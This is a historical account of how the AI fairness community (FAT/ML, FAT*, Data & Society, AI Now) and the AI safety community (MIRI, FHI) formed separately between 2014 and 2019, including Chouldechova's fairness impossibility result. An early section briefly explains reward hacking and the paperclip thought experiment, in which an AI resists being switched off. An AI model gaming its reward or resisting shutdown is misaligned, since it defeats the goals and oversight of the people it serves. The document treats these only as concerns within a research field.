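# How the Fairness and AI Safety Communities Formed Separately, 2014–2019

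## The two communities and the situation in 2014

Between 2014 and 2019, two research communities formed around the harms that artificial intelligence (AI) causes or might cause. The fairness community studied discrimination, accountability and transparency in algorithms that companies and governments were already using to make decisions about people. The safety community studied accidents, misaligned goals and loss of control, often in systems that nobody had yet built. Each community set up its own institutes and meetings, and few people belonged to both.

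### One technology, two worries

Both communities were concerned mainly with machine learning, in which a program improves at a task by finding patterns in data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote out. In the most common form, classification, the data are past cases with known answers, such as loans marked "repaid" or "defaulted". A training procedure adjusts the program, or model, until its answers match the known ones as often as possible, and its builders then check how accurately it labels new cases. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (Andrus, Dean and colleagues, 2021), which compares the research fields that grew up around AI's social risks, describes the method as exploiting statistical correlations to raise some measure of performance. Both communities' concerns start from the fact that high accuracy does not by itself make the resulting decisions good.

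The fairness community worried that such programs treat groups of people unjustly. A model might misjudge 5 per cent of 900 loan applicants from a majority group and 30 per cent of 100 applicants from a minority. It would be wrong about 75 of the 1,000 people, so its builders could report 92.5 per cent accuracy even though minority applicants were six times as likely to be misjudged. Past discrimination can also enter through the data, since a model trained on an employer's old hiring decisions will tend to reproduce the employer's old preferences. Similar problems arise when police use predictions to decide where to patrol, or when judges consult risk scores before deciding whether to hold defendants until trial. The American legal term for a neutral-looking practice that disadvantages a protected group, intentionally or not, is disparate impact.

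The safety community worried that a capable system might pursue a goal nobody intended. Designers have to state a goal formally, as a score or reward, and people are bad at spelling out everything they care about. A program may then earn a high score in a way its designers did not want, which researchers call reward hacking. This does little harm in a video game, but the safety community feared the same failure in a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. A well-known thought experiment imagines a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. With enough ability, it would turn everything within reach into paperclips and stop anyone from switching it off, because it could not make paperclips while off. Alignment is the task of making a system pursue the goals its designers or users intend. Andrus and colleagues, who find the paperclip story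 too narrow, describe the central risk in this field as extinction and the central risk in fairness research as inequity.

Described this way, the two worries seem related. In both, a system does well by its formal measure but causes a harm that the measure did not count. They differ over whose intentions matter. If a lender wants to avoid minority customers, a model that does exactly what he wants is aligned in the narrow sense, but to the fairness community it is about the worst case there is. The worries also differ in time scale and in the number of people at risk. These differences do not obviously explain why two groups worried about the same technology built separate institutes and conferences. Epidemiologists who study pandemics, for example, work in the same schools of public health as those who study lead paint.

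### Before 2014

Computer scientists who mined databases for rules had encountered the problem of discrimination some years earlier. In *Discrimination aware data mining*, Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2008) asked how to guarantee that rules for approving credit or benefits do not discriminate. They showed that deleting race, sex and similar attributes from the data is not enough when other background knowledge is available. A rule that refuses credit to everyone in a certain postcode does not mention race, but if nearly everyone there belongs to one minority, the rule in effect refuses credit by race. They formally showed how such knowledge links apparently safe rules to discriminatory ones, and tried the approach on a German dataset of credit applicants.

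By October 2011, a European group of computer scientists and lawyers had set out a programme for the subject in *Big data mining, fairness and privacy* (Pedreschi, Calders and colleagues, 2011), which they called a vision statement for interdisciplinary research. The programme was not widely known. Cathy O'Neil, a data scientist, left her job at an advertising company that same year to study these questions. In *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014), a post on her blog mathbabe, she recalled that as far as she knew, nobody else had been thinking about them.

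Latanya Sweeney of Harvard University produced the evidence that was easiest for an outsider to grasp. A Google search for her name had brought up an advertisement suggesting that she had an arrest record, although the company behind the advertisement had no such record under her name. In *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery*, Sweeney (2013) tested whether such advertisements were linked to race. She took 63 first names, nearly all from earlier studies of which names parents gave mainly to black or to white babies, and searched the web for real people with those names. She then looked up the resulting 2,184 full names on two websites that carried Google's advertisements. Names such as DeShawn and Jermaine brought up advertisements suggesting an arrest in 81 to 86 per cent of searches on one site and 92 to 95 per cent on the other. For names such as Geoffrey and Jill, the word "arrest" appeared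 in 23 to 29 per cent of searches on one site and 0 to 60 per cent on the other.

The overall gap was smaller than in these striking cases. On the site with more of the advertisements, a black-identifying name was 25 per cent more likely to draw one that suggested an arrest. Dustin, a name given mostly to white babies, was one exception, drawing such advertisements in 81 per cent of searches on one site and in all of them on the other. Sweeney could not say what had produced the pattern. The advertiser maintained that it had supplied Google with the same texts for groups of last names, without regard to first names, and Google's automated auction decided what appeared. American rules against employment discrimination do not cover an advertisement that merely hints at an arrest. Racial patterns that could be measured but not traced to a responsible party became a typical subject of study for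 the fairness community.

The safety community's precursors were further from mainstream computer science. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, with Brian and Sabine Atkins, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit outside any university, to hasten the arrival of AI smarter than humans. By the institute's own account, Yudkowsky concluded within about three years that aligning such a system with human values would be a problem in its own right, and the institute turned most of its research to it. It was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Yudkowsky built a following with blog posts about reasoning, morality and AI, and the web forum LessWrong grew out of those posts.

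The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, initially for three years, with money from the author and donor James Martin. Artificial intelligence (AI) was not its main subject, and its first large project was on the ethics of human enhancement. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, an avowedly partial history, the long-serving member Sandberg (2024) recalls that the institute then had three salaried researchers besides the director and sometimes took on less relevant work to pay the bills. Its members had long discussed existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009, and its chapter on AI grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence*. The institute hired two technical researchers on AI safety, in 2011 and 2012.

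By then it had some contact with computer scientists. Demis Hassabis, from the newly founded company DeepMind, spoke at its conference in January 2011, and Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, gave the keynote at another in Oxford in 2013. But the precursors of the two communities worked in different institutions well before 2014, and any explanation of the separation that begins with a later quarrel has to account for that. Work on discrimination came out of university departments of computer science and law, while work on superintelligence depended on a non-profit and on a small institute whose founders wanted to shield it from ordinary academic pressures.

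### What changed in 2014

In a speech about intelligence gathering on 17 January 2014, President Obama asked his counsellor John Podesta to spend 90 days reviewing "big data", the collection and analysis of very large sets of information. The Executive Office of the President published the working group's findings on 1 May as *Big Data* (2014), which went well beyond government surveillance. Podesta's group warned that companies could "digitally redline" unwanted customers, employees or tenants. American banks had practised redlining by drawing boundaries around neighbourhoods where they would not lend, which shut out black, Latino, Asian and Jewish borrowers for decades. The group also described firms that sold consumer profiles under headings such as "Ethnic Second-City Strugglers", and scores for individuals that the laws on credit reports did not cover.

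Two of its examples show how discrimination can arise without intent. Boston had developed a phone app, Street Bump, that used the phone's motion sensor to report damaged roads. Before the launch, its developers realised that poor and elderly residents were less likely to own smartphones, so repairs might shift towards wealthier districts, and they gave the app to the city's road inspectors first. The other example was E-Verify, a federal database that employers use to check whether new staff may legally work. In 2009 evaluators found that it wrongly failed to confirm 0.3 per cent of citizens at first, against 2.1 per cent of non-citizens. Over five years the rate of initial mismatches fell by 60 per cent for citizens and 30 per cent for non-citizens. The Executive Office of the President presented this as progress. Both groups did benefit, but the ratio between their rates grew because the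 citizens' rate fell faster, so whether the system became fairer depends on the measure used.

Of the six recommendations in the White House's *FACT SHEET* (2014), five concern privacy and the handling of data. Only one addresses discrimination, asking federal agencies to build the technical expertise to stop it. Researchers took up that recommendation. Hardt and Barocas cited the White House review at length in *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, which announced the first workshop of that name (FAT/ML) for 12 December 2014.

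Machine learning was meanwhile improving, and much of the progress came from deep learning, which trains networks of simple computing units arranged in many layers. The idea dates from the mid-twentieth century but soon fell out of favour. As Andrus and colleagues explain, it had great success only once computing power and data became plentiful. Deep learning made systems harder for the fairness community to scrutinise, because even the builders of a deep network often cannot say why it gave a particular answer. The rapid progress also made superintelligence seem less remote to the people who worried about it.

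That subject reached newspaper readers on 1 May 2014, the day the White House published its review. Four scientists, Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014), wrote *Transcendence Looks at the Implications of Artificial Intelligence* for The Independent, a British newspaper. They used the release of a Hollywood film to argue that creating AI might be both the biggest event in human history and the last. They pointed to self-driving cars and a computer's victory in the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and repeated an argument from 1965 that machines with superhuman intelligence could keep improving their own design. They wrote that little serious research on the danger existed outside four non-profit institutes, including MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute. The article mentions autonomous weapons and lost jobs as nearer problems, but not discrimination. In August the entrepreneur Elon Musk, who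 had been reading *Superintelligence*, told his followers that "we need to be super careful" with AI. Newcomb (2014) reported the remark for ABC News in *What Elon Musk Says Could Be More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons*.

### Names that came later

"AI ethics" and "AI safety" became the usual names for two camps only after these events. The first FAT/ML workshop was held at the NeurIPS conference, then abbreviated NIPS. Its abstract in the conference archive discusses machine learning and discriminatory effects without using the word "ethics" or the term "artificial intelligence". MIRI acknowledges that the word "alignment" arrived more than a decade after it began working on the problem. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) describes two dominant and divisive camps and dates the formal shape of both fields to the mid-2010s, with older roots in technology ethics,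 the social study of science and safety engineering. Applying that division to 2014 makes two loose groups of people look like organised parties.

Dean, Gilbert and colleagues (2021), in *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research*, advise that labels such as "safety" and "fair" "ought not be taken too seriously", because, despite the names, researchers across these fields broadly agree that a good system must be both safe and fair. They see the difference in how the fields turn these words into technical problems. Safety researchers try to have a system learn from people's behaviour what they want, while fairness researchers start from standards that courts and other institutions already apply and try to restate them for an algorithm.

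Some people fit neither camp. In 2008 and 2009 the computer scientist Eric Horvitz, then president of the main American association for AI research, commissioned a panel with one team on near-term concerns, another on speculative long-term outcomes and a third on law and ethics. *Reflections and Framing* (Horvitz, 2014) traces the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, a Stanford project to assess the field at intervals for a century, back to that panel. Engineers of robots and self-driving cars had their own safety tradition, which came from aerospace and control theory and dealt with physical accidents. Campaigners against autonomous weapons had been organising since 2013.

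There is some doubt about whether these were two communities. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, treats them as one and lists FAT/ML, OpenAI and the Algorithmic Justice League together as its creations. A year later, Andrus and colleagues described "siloed fields" with little exchange between them. The two accounts are compatible because Belfield looked at public campaigns and Andrus and colleagues looked at research agendas, and people can support the same campaign without reading each other's papers.

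### Timeline

Most of the dates after 2014 in this list come from Belfield. The dates of the Future of Life Institute's founding and first conference come from the institute's *Our history*, and the year for Data & Society comes from Personal Democracy's speaker biography, *danah boyd*.

- **2000:** Yudkowsky and the Atkinses found the organisation now called MIRI.
- **2005:** Bostrom founds the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford.
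- **2008:** Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini publish their paper on discrimination in data mining.
- **January 2013:** Sweeney releases her study of online advertisements.
- **2013:** The social media scholar danah boyd founds the research institute Data & Society.
- **1 May 2014:** The White House publishes its review of big data.
- **May 2014:** The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, holds its launch event at MIT.
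- **12 December 2014:** The first FAT/ML workshop meets in Montreal.
- **2–5 January 2015:** The Future of Life Institute holds a conference on beneficial AI in Puerto Rico.
- **December 2015:** OpenAI begins as a non-profit research laboratory.
- **August 2016:** The Center for Human-Compatible AI opens at the University of California, Berkeley.
- **September 2016:** The Partnership on AI forms, with companies and non-profits as members.
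- **November 2016:** The Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against bias in AI, begins work.
- **January 2017:** A conference at Asilomar, California, produces a widely signed set of AI principles.
- **November 2017:** The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, opens in New York.
- **February 2018:** FAT*, a stand-alone conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, meets for the first time.
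- **April 2018:** Some 3,000 Google employees sign a letter against Project Maven, a contract with the US Department of Defense.

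## From a workshop to a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency

The fairness community based its case on systems already in use. Researchers could count the people a bank's or court's algorithm had flagged or rejected, compare groups, and ask the institution to explain any differences. The organisers of the community's main conference made this case in a statement of purpose, which appears in *ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency*, a notice for the 2020 meeting from UPF, a university in Barcelona. They acknowledged that such systems bring many benefits, but worried that they can also entrench existing biases, hinder due process and leave people knowing far less than the companies that hold their data.

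People could make this argument without a forecast, as long as someone was answerable for the decisions. The Slovenian blog Podatkovje passed on the call for papers for the second FAT/ML workshop in *Workshop on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning* (2015). The call warned that decision-makers would hide behind their software and plead "the algorithm made me do it". Holding them to account requires records of past decisions and an institution that made them. A system that nobody has built has neither, which may be one reason why no paper at the community's first two conferences had "superintelligence" in its title.

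### Montreal, December 2014

Solon Barocas of Princeton University and Moritz Hardt of IBM Research organized the first FAT/ML workshop, one of more than thirty at the 2014 NIPS machine learning conference. In their proposal, printed in the workshop book (NIPS, 2014), they presented fairness as both a constraint on practical machine learning and a source of new computational problems. They asked which formal definitions of fairness would be meaningful, how to remove a classifier's biases while keeping it accurate, and whether it would stay accurate once outsiders could see which signals it relied on, since people who know what a lender looks for can change their behaviour to match. They promised speakers from social science, information security, policy and law as well as machine learning.

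One of the speakers was Hanna Wallach, a machine learning researcher at Microsoft who had moved into computational social science. In *Big Data, Machine Learning, and the Social Sciences*, a near transcript of her talk, she remarked on how varied the backgrounds in the room were. In extracts reprinted by The Living Library, she argued that bias and inclusion were new problems only to computer scientists, and that companies and governments should hire social scientists in large numbers. She also wanted researchers to start with a social question and then collect the data it required, because readily available data contain few examples from minorities. She used an example from Hardt in which a program learns to tell real user names from fake ones, mostly with examples from a culture where names are short and common. The program may then reject real people whose names are long and unusual.

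Cathy O'Neil, the data scientist and blogger, arrived in the middle of this talk. She liked Wallach's idea but doubted that finance would adopt it. Technology companies had a history of employing social scientists, she wrote on mathbabe, while finance had none and showed no sign of starting. She also described experiments by Michael Tschantz and Anupam Datta, who had created simulated web users that differed only in sex and recorded which advertisements Google showed them. Google showed the simulated men many more advertisements for coaching towards jobs that paid over $200,000. As with Sweeney's study of names, it was unclear whether Google or the advertisers were responsible. O'Neil added that Google changes its algorithm constantly, so the same experiment an hour later might give a different result.

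Other speakers proposed remedies. Sorelle Friedler, working with Carlos Scheidegger and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, suggested ranking people only against others in their own group. As O'Neil explained it, a mathematics department that wanted women to make up 40 per cent of its graduate students would rank men and women separately and admit the top of each list. O'Neil noted that this is essentially affirmative action, and she approved. Ed Felten and Joshua Kroll proposed an encrypted paper trail to prove that an agency had applied the same algorithm to everyone, though this would not show whether the algorithm itself was fair. David Robinson and Harlan Yu had worked with civil rights groups and contributed to the White House review of big data. After their talk, the participants decided that they needed stories of wronged people to counter the hand-picked examples that legislators hear in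 committee.

The workshop mixed technical work with civil rights politics from the beginning. O'Neil's closing panel argued about whether lenders should publish their credit-scoring models, and she thought the day was a great success. Before the workshop, in *FATML and next Saturday's Eric Garner protest* (2014) on her blog mathbabe, she wrote that she hoped to get back to New York in time for a march against police violence. The march was prompted by the death of Garner, a black man whom a police officer had put in a chokehold.

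### Later workshops and a change of question

The workshop met every year, though not always alongside machine learning researchers. The second was held with ICML, another leading machine learning conference, in Lille on 11 July 2015. According to FAT/ML's *3rd Workshop on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning* (2016), the third took place in New York on 18 November 2016 with a meeting of the Data Transparency Lab. When the technical blog Nuit Blanche (2016) announced the livestream, its author was also discussing a new paper on trying to recognise criminals from identity photographs. Some readers wanted the paper withdrawn, and the blogger thought that whatever the program had learned to classify had nothing to do with criminality. A fourth workshop followed in 2017, and the fifth met with ICML in Stockholm on 14 and 15 July 2018.

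In 2014 the organisers had wanted meaningful formal definitions of fairness. In their call for the Stockholm meeting, the organisers of FAT/ML (2018) also asked who should decide what is fair once fairness becomes an objective for a machine, and whether turning fairness into a computational problem is itself dangerous. *The Authority of "Fair" in Machine Learning* (2017) had already called for a broader community to take part in that decision. Much of this change stemmed from a mathematical result from 2016.

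### Two fair scores that cannot both be had

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2016) addressed a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial score that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had reported that COMPAS wrongly flagged black defendants far more often than white ones. The vendor answered that a high score was equally reliable for both groups. The paper showed that both claims could be true, because if a high score is equally reliable for two groups that reoffend at different rates, the score's error rates for those groups must differ.

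Her result rests on four quantities, each of which one can work out separately for any group:

- p, the base rate, is the share of the group who go on to reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value or precision, is the share of people with a high-risk label who do reoffend.
- FNR, the false negative rate or miss rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the score labels low risk.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people who do not reoffend but whom the score labels high risk.

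For any group, these are related by the identity

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR).

In a hypothetical example, a score has the same precision (0.8) and the same miss rate (0.2) for two groups of 1,000 people. The groups differ only in that half of Group A reoffends and a fifth of Group B does.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffend and have a high-risk label | 400 | 160 |
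| All high-risk labels | 500 | 200 |
| High-risk labels that are wrong | 100 | 40 |
| Do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

The proof follows from the figures in the table. A miss rate of 0.2 means that the score labels 80 per cent of reoffenders high-risk, which is p × (1 − FNR) of the group. A precision of 0.8 means one wrong high-risk label for every four right ones, a ratio of (1 − PPV) / PPV. Multiplying these two quantities gives the wrong labels as a share of the group, and dividing by 1 − p, the share who did not reoffend, gives the false positive rate. A member of Group A who does not reoffend is therefore four times as likely to get a high-risk label as one in Group B, even though the label is equally likely to be correct in both groups.

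Better programming does not remove the conflict unless it eliminates false alarms. If the designers cut Group A's false positive rate to 5 per cent and kept precision at 0.8, the identity would require a miss rate of 80 per cent in that group, so the score would miss 400 of the group's 500 reoffenders. If they instead let Group B's false positive rate rise to 20 per cent with the miss rates unchanged, precision in Group B would drop to 50 per cent, and a judge would have to interpret the same label differently for each group. The conflict does not arise when the groups reoffend at the same rate.

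In the COMPAS data that Chouldechova analysed, from Broward County in Florida, 51 per cent of black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended. The false positive rate was 45 per cent for black defendants and 23 per cent for white defendants, while the false negative rates were 28 and 48 per cent respectively. In the same year, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) reached a parallel result for scores with many levels in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. Chouldechova explains in the longer version of her paper that if each score corresponds to the same chance of reoffending in both groups, the groups cannot also match on both the average score among non-reoffenders and the average score among reoffenders.

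Each standard harms some people, so statistics cannot settle the choice between them. Suppose a high-risk label adds twelve months to a sentence. Among people who would not have reoffended, members of Group A then serve 1.8 months more on average than members of Group B, because Chouldechova's formula multiplies the extra penalty by the 15-point gap in false positive rates. She calls this a disparate impact, using the legal term loosely. The effect depends as much on how an institution uses the score as on the score itself. The federal courts use their own risk instrument to support efforts to reduce reoffending. A high-risk label there may bring help, so the gap could favour the group with more false positives. Equalising the error rates would often require a separate cut-off for each race, which invites a legal challenge. The base rates are also disputable, since recorded reoffending depends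 partly on whom the police arrest.

Chouldechova wrote that fairness is "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". She did not conclude that courts should give up risk scores, and cited a large literature that found them more accurate than professional judgement. Her result left the choice of fairness standard to judges, legislators and the public, so a workshop for machine learning researchers was poorly suited to discussing it.

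### A conference of its own

The subject had also spread beyond machine learning. Researchers on language processing and on data transparency were running sister workshops, and RecSys' *Workshop on Responsible Recommendation* (2017) covered the systems that suggest films, products and news. The organisers wanted to bring these groups together, and the asterisk in the name FAT* is a programmer's wildcard that stands for any of the fields. In their call for participation for 2019, they described the conference as a spin-off that would connect the issues across many more areas of computing. In ACM FAccT's press release for the first meeting, they said they also wanted to bring technical researchers together with scholars of law, public policy and social science. They did not mention a more practical reason for holding a conference, which was that workshop papers were short and did not count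 as formal publications.

The first FAT* conference was held on 23 and 24 February 2018 at New York University's law school. The conference's organisers later reported that it sold out, with 450 people attending from universities, companies and public policy. Foundations and technology companies, including Google and Facebook, funded it. Barocas was general chair, and Friedler, who had proposed the separate rankings in Montreal, was one of two programme chairs.

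Latanya Sweeney gave the first keynote, titled "Saving Humanity". In her abstract in the ACM FAccT programme, she raised the possibility that humanity itself was at risk, a concern that would have fitted in at Bostrom's institute in Oxford. But the danger she had in mind was that unelected designers were making policy through their products, and that every legal protection was up for renegotiation depending on what the technology allowed. The next day Deborah Hellman, a law professor at the University of Virginia, surveyed the disagreements among lawyers and philosophers about when it is wrong to distinguish between people, and the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork responded.

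Some of the tutorials were meant to translate between fields. A lawyer from a legal aid society, a statistician and an entrepreneur explained pretrial detention to computer scientists. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan presented "21 Fairness Definitions and Their Politics" to social scientists. One of the two best-paper prizes went to a mathematical analysis of how much accuracy a classifier loses when it has to be fair. Chouldechova and three colleagues won the other for a case study of a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where officials used predicted risk to help decide which calls to investigate.

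The conference still leaned towards computing in 2018. ACM FAccT's list of organisers for that year shows six tracks for papers. Five covered branches of computing or the auditing of algorithms, and law, policy and social science shared the sixth.

The conference joined the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society for computer scientists, in time for its second meeting, held in Atlanta from 29 to 31 January 2019. The programme grew from 17 papers to 41 and the reviewing committee from 46 people to 122, according to Biometric Update's *ACM to host conference on algorithmic fairness, accountability, and transparency*. The organisers expected more than 500 participants and offered over 80 scholarships. Glenn Rodriguez, who fought a COMPAS assessment after he was denied parole, spoke alongside Cynthia Conti-Cook in a tutorial named after that fight. At least one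 participant came from the safety community's institutions. Smitha Milli, a graduate student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, presented two papers (CHAI, 2019).

Shin (2019), a data scientist who attended both the New York and Atlanta meetings, thought the field had matured. In New York, many speakers had shown examples of biased systems and debated how to define fairness mathematically, while in Atlanta more of them modelled how the effects of bias spread. A tutorial by two Google researchers, Ben Hutchinson and Margaret Mitchell, gave him historical perspective. During the civil rights movement in the 1960s, American researchers on standardised tests had argued over rival definitions of fairness and had already noticed that predicting an outcome and deciding what to do about it are different problems. Shin regretted that a long federal government shutdown had kept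 many of the officials who might have turned the research into policy away from Atlanta.

### Criticism from within

Much of the sharpest criticism of the conference came from people who took part in it. In *Critical reflections on FAT\* 2018*, a blog post about the New York meeting, Benthall objected to what he called the mathematisation of ethics. He accepted the impossibility results and wrote that they had exposed fairness as a political question with no compelling scientific answer, as people outside computer science had long known. But he complained that participants kept looking for "technical band-aids" for social and economic problems. He argued that a large technology company responds to profit, regulation and its customers, so it would have reasons to be unfair even if its engineers knew exactly how to be fair.

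Benthall noticed that few of the papers criticised such companies directly and that many dealt with software in city governments. The programme only partly supports this, since at least three of the 17 papers examined online advertising, online personalisation or commercial face analysis. Gender Shades, the paper on face analysis, was his most awkward example. It found higher error rates for darker-skinned women, and companies responded by making their products more accurate. Some in the audience counted this as a victory, but others could not celebrate improving a surveillance technology. Benthall thought the conference had glossed over this disagreement, and he proposed adding a "J", for justice, to its name.

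A year later, Friedler, Venkatasubramanian and danah boyd, who co-chaired the Atlanta conference, made a related argument in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, written with Andrew Selbst and Janet Vertesi. The paper describes five "traps", which Jo Bates, of the University of Sheffield's Information School, summarised in *Fairness, accountability and transparency in Machine Learning?* (2019). The designers of the risk score above could fall into all five. They might test the model and ignore the judge who reads its score, or suppose that a formula captures everything people mean by fairness. They might sell a score built for one county to another, or fail to foresee how judges will behave once they have it. They might also never ask whether the court needs a score.

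Bates also described an experiment by Ben Green and Yiling Chen that illustrates the first of these traps. Green and Chen asked online workers to estimate defendants' risk with the help of an algorithm's prediction. The participants did worse than the algorithm even when they could see its prediction, and they could not judge how accurate either they or the algorithm had been. Seeing the prediction also led them to raise their estimates more for black defendants and lower them more for white ones. The participants were not judges, so the result may not apply in a courtroom, but it does show that testing an algorithm by itself can miss a bias that arises when people use it.

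According to Bates, "a good few" of the other Atlanta papers fell into the traps. She reported strong support, in the room and online, for Pratyusha Ria Kalluri, a Stanford doctoral student who questioned whether the vocabulary of fairness, accountability and transparency had much to do with justice. Friedler and Venkatasubramanian continued to do technical work, and at the same meeting they presented a comparison of methods for making classifiers fairer. The programme also included Benthall's paper on racial categories.

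The organisers gave the critics more room. In June 2019, in *Look out for the FAT\*2020 CfP*, Ganesh told a mailing list of internet researchers that the conference, which was primarily for computer science and law, would have a new track for the social sciences and humanities. She conceded that people in those fields might look at earlier papers and feel the conference was not for them. For the January 2020 meeting in Barcelona, the organisers appointed separate selection committees for computer science, law, and the social sciences and humanities (ACM FAT\*, 2020). Raicu, in *The "E" Word*, reported that the meeting drew 291 submissions, 80 per cent more than the year before. Immediately after the meeting, the organisers changed the conference's name to ACM FAccT, as they had promised in Atlanta.

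Shin (2020), in *Critiquing and rethinking at ACM FAT 2020*, welcomed the new tracks and a series of sessions that brought in activists and others from outside universities, but still called the event a computer science conference. Speakers had eight minutes each, and some of the computer scientists used their time to show slides full of equations.

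## Data &amp; Society and the AI Now Institute

Social scientists and lawyers in the fairness community could do slower research at two institutes in New York, Data & Society and the AI Now Institute. A study based on a hundred interviews, for example, was hard to present in an eight-minute conference talk. The institutes' three founders all worked for Microsoft or Google at the time, and both institutes took money from technology companies. By 2019, critics were publicly asking whether research done under those conditions could be independent.

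### Why a separate institute

danah boyd, who writes her name in lower case, started out in computer graphics, went on to study how teenagers use social media, and had worked at Microsoft Research since 2009. In an interview with ACM (2022), she recalled that before she founded Data & Society, individual researchers were doing excellent work on data and technology, but at different institutions and in different disciplines. She thought they would have more influence on public debate as a network. She also wanted people with different ideas of what counts as knowledge to find out where they agreed and to say clearly why they disagreed. A university department, which usually hires and promotes by the standards of one discipline, is badly suited to that.

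boyd gave this account nine years after the event, but it fits the first call for fellows, which the blog Boing Boing quoted in *NYC think-tank devoted to critical analysis of Big Data seeks fellows* (2013). The institute wanted researchers, entrepreneurs, activists, journalists and "geeks" who could see both the opportunities and the challenges in the growing supply of data. The quoted passage mentions neither discrimination nor artificial intelligence.

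Kate Crawford of Microsoft Research and Meredith Whittaker, who led Google's Open Research group, founded AI Now four years later. Their reason, according to Crawford, was that the money and energy going into AI code had left less for thinking about its social, economic and ethical side. Gershgorn (2017), in *The field of AI research is about to get way bigger*, went further and wrote that there was almost no academic or corporate research on how AI affects society. That overlooked several years of FAT/ML workshops and Data & Society. Whittaker still wanted to stay in touch with engineers. She told Quartz, which published Gershgorn's report, that part of the institute's work would be to ask the people who build AI systems what they were assuming and what they would want to know.

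### Data & Society

boyd set up the institute in 2013 with a gift from Microsoft, according to Data & Society's *Statement on Organizational Independence and Gift Acceptance* (2023). It opened to the public in 2014, which is why its own publications give both years as the founding date. At first it consisted of twelve fellows in a borrowed meeting room, as the programme for its tenth anniversary, *Foreseeable Futures at 10* (2024), records.

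Foundations soon gave more. Press reports put the MacArthur Foundation's early support at $1.2 million. The foundation's *Data & Society Research Institute* lists two awards in 2014 totalling $1.275 million. The larger, $875,000 over three and a half years, was for work on privacy and trust in online learning. The other $400,000 was for a study of "intelligent systems", software that exercises judgement in place of human managers in fields such as medicine, finance and transport. More than two-thirds of the money went to a subject not closely related to algorithmic discrimination.

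MacArthur had already funded boyd's doctoral research. Inside Philanthropy's *A New Think Tank on Data and Society* reports that the two grants came from a programme that made only about five awards a year, and that Gates, Omidyar and Ford were also early funders. John Palfrey, a founding member of the institute's board, later became MacArthur's president.

The institute's best-known method was ethnography, in which researchers interview and observe people at length to learn how a technology affects their lives. For *Beyond Disruption*, Julia Ticona, Alexandra Mateescu and Alex Rosenblat drew on interviews with more than 100 domestic workers and ride-hailing drivers in large American cities. They concluded that it was naive to expect technology to flatten old inequalities through standardisation and scale. Unlike Sweeney's count of advertisements, such interviews cannot yield a rate, but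 they can reveal problems that nobody had thought to count. The New York mayor's office for economic opportunity passed the findings on.

Other publications were for decision-makers with little time to read. *Algorithmic Accountability: A Primer* warned of "technological redlining", much as the White House review had in 2014. In *Fairness in Precision Medicine*, Kadija Ferryman and Mikaela Pitcan asked where bias could enter as researchers collect, share and interpret the several sources of patient data used to tailor treatment. The institute released the study with an introduction for general readers and a map of the main organisations in the field.

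The staff also put a good deal of effort into bringing people together. Data & Society's *Annual Report 2017–2018* counts more than 850 guests at its talks and in-house events in about a year. Each year's fellows included data scientists, engineers, lawyers, librarians, historians and activists, who pursued their own projects and helped with the institute's. The Knight Foundation's *Data & Society to help foster understanding of data-driven technologies* (2016) announced a $250,000 grant for public outreach, which included training researchers to deal with journalists.

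One workshop used language close to the safety community's. Madeleine Clare Elish invited government cybersecurity staff, product designers, social scientists, computer scientists and activists to discuss "safe and secure AI". Her title, "When Humans Attack!", reversed the usual worry about machines attacking people. The participants discussed the weaknesses of machine intelligence against human attackers.

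AI was one of Data & Society's four lines of research in 2017–18, alongside disinformation, labour and health. Its researchers planned to add fairness in machine learning to their AI work in 2019, the year boyd helped to chair FAT* in Atlanta. The institute's public stance had also changed. When MacArthur renewed its support in 2016, the foundation said the institute promoted informed debate "instead of taking a particular position". In 2018 Janet Haven, the new executive director, wrote of a strategy that "asserts the values of fairness, accountability, and justice".

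### The AI Now Institute

Crawford and Whittaker chaired the first AI Now symposium with the Obama White House in July 2016 and held the second at the MIT Media Lab in the summer of 2017. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now 2017 Symposium* (2017) records their opening talk at the second. They credited the FAT/ML workshop with supporting a surge of research on bias, but most of their examples concerned how institutions use systems once they have them.

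The Chicago police kept a "heat list" of people flagged by a program. Researchers from RAND, a policy research organisation, studied the list for a year and found that it did nothing to reduce violent crime, while the people on it faced more harassment and arrests. Crawford and Whittaker treated this as automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's decision even when it is wrong. Equalising the program's error rates across racial groups would not have corrected that bias. Crawford and Whittaker also praised a satirical app that mapped financial crime instead of street crime and showed Boston's financial district as a hotbed, an example of how the offences people choose to record determine where a predictive system sends the police.

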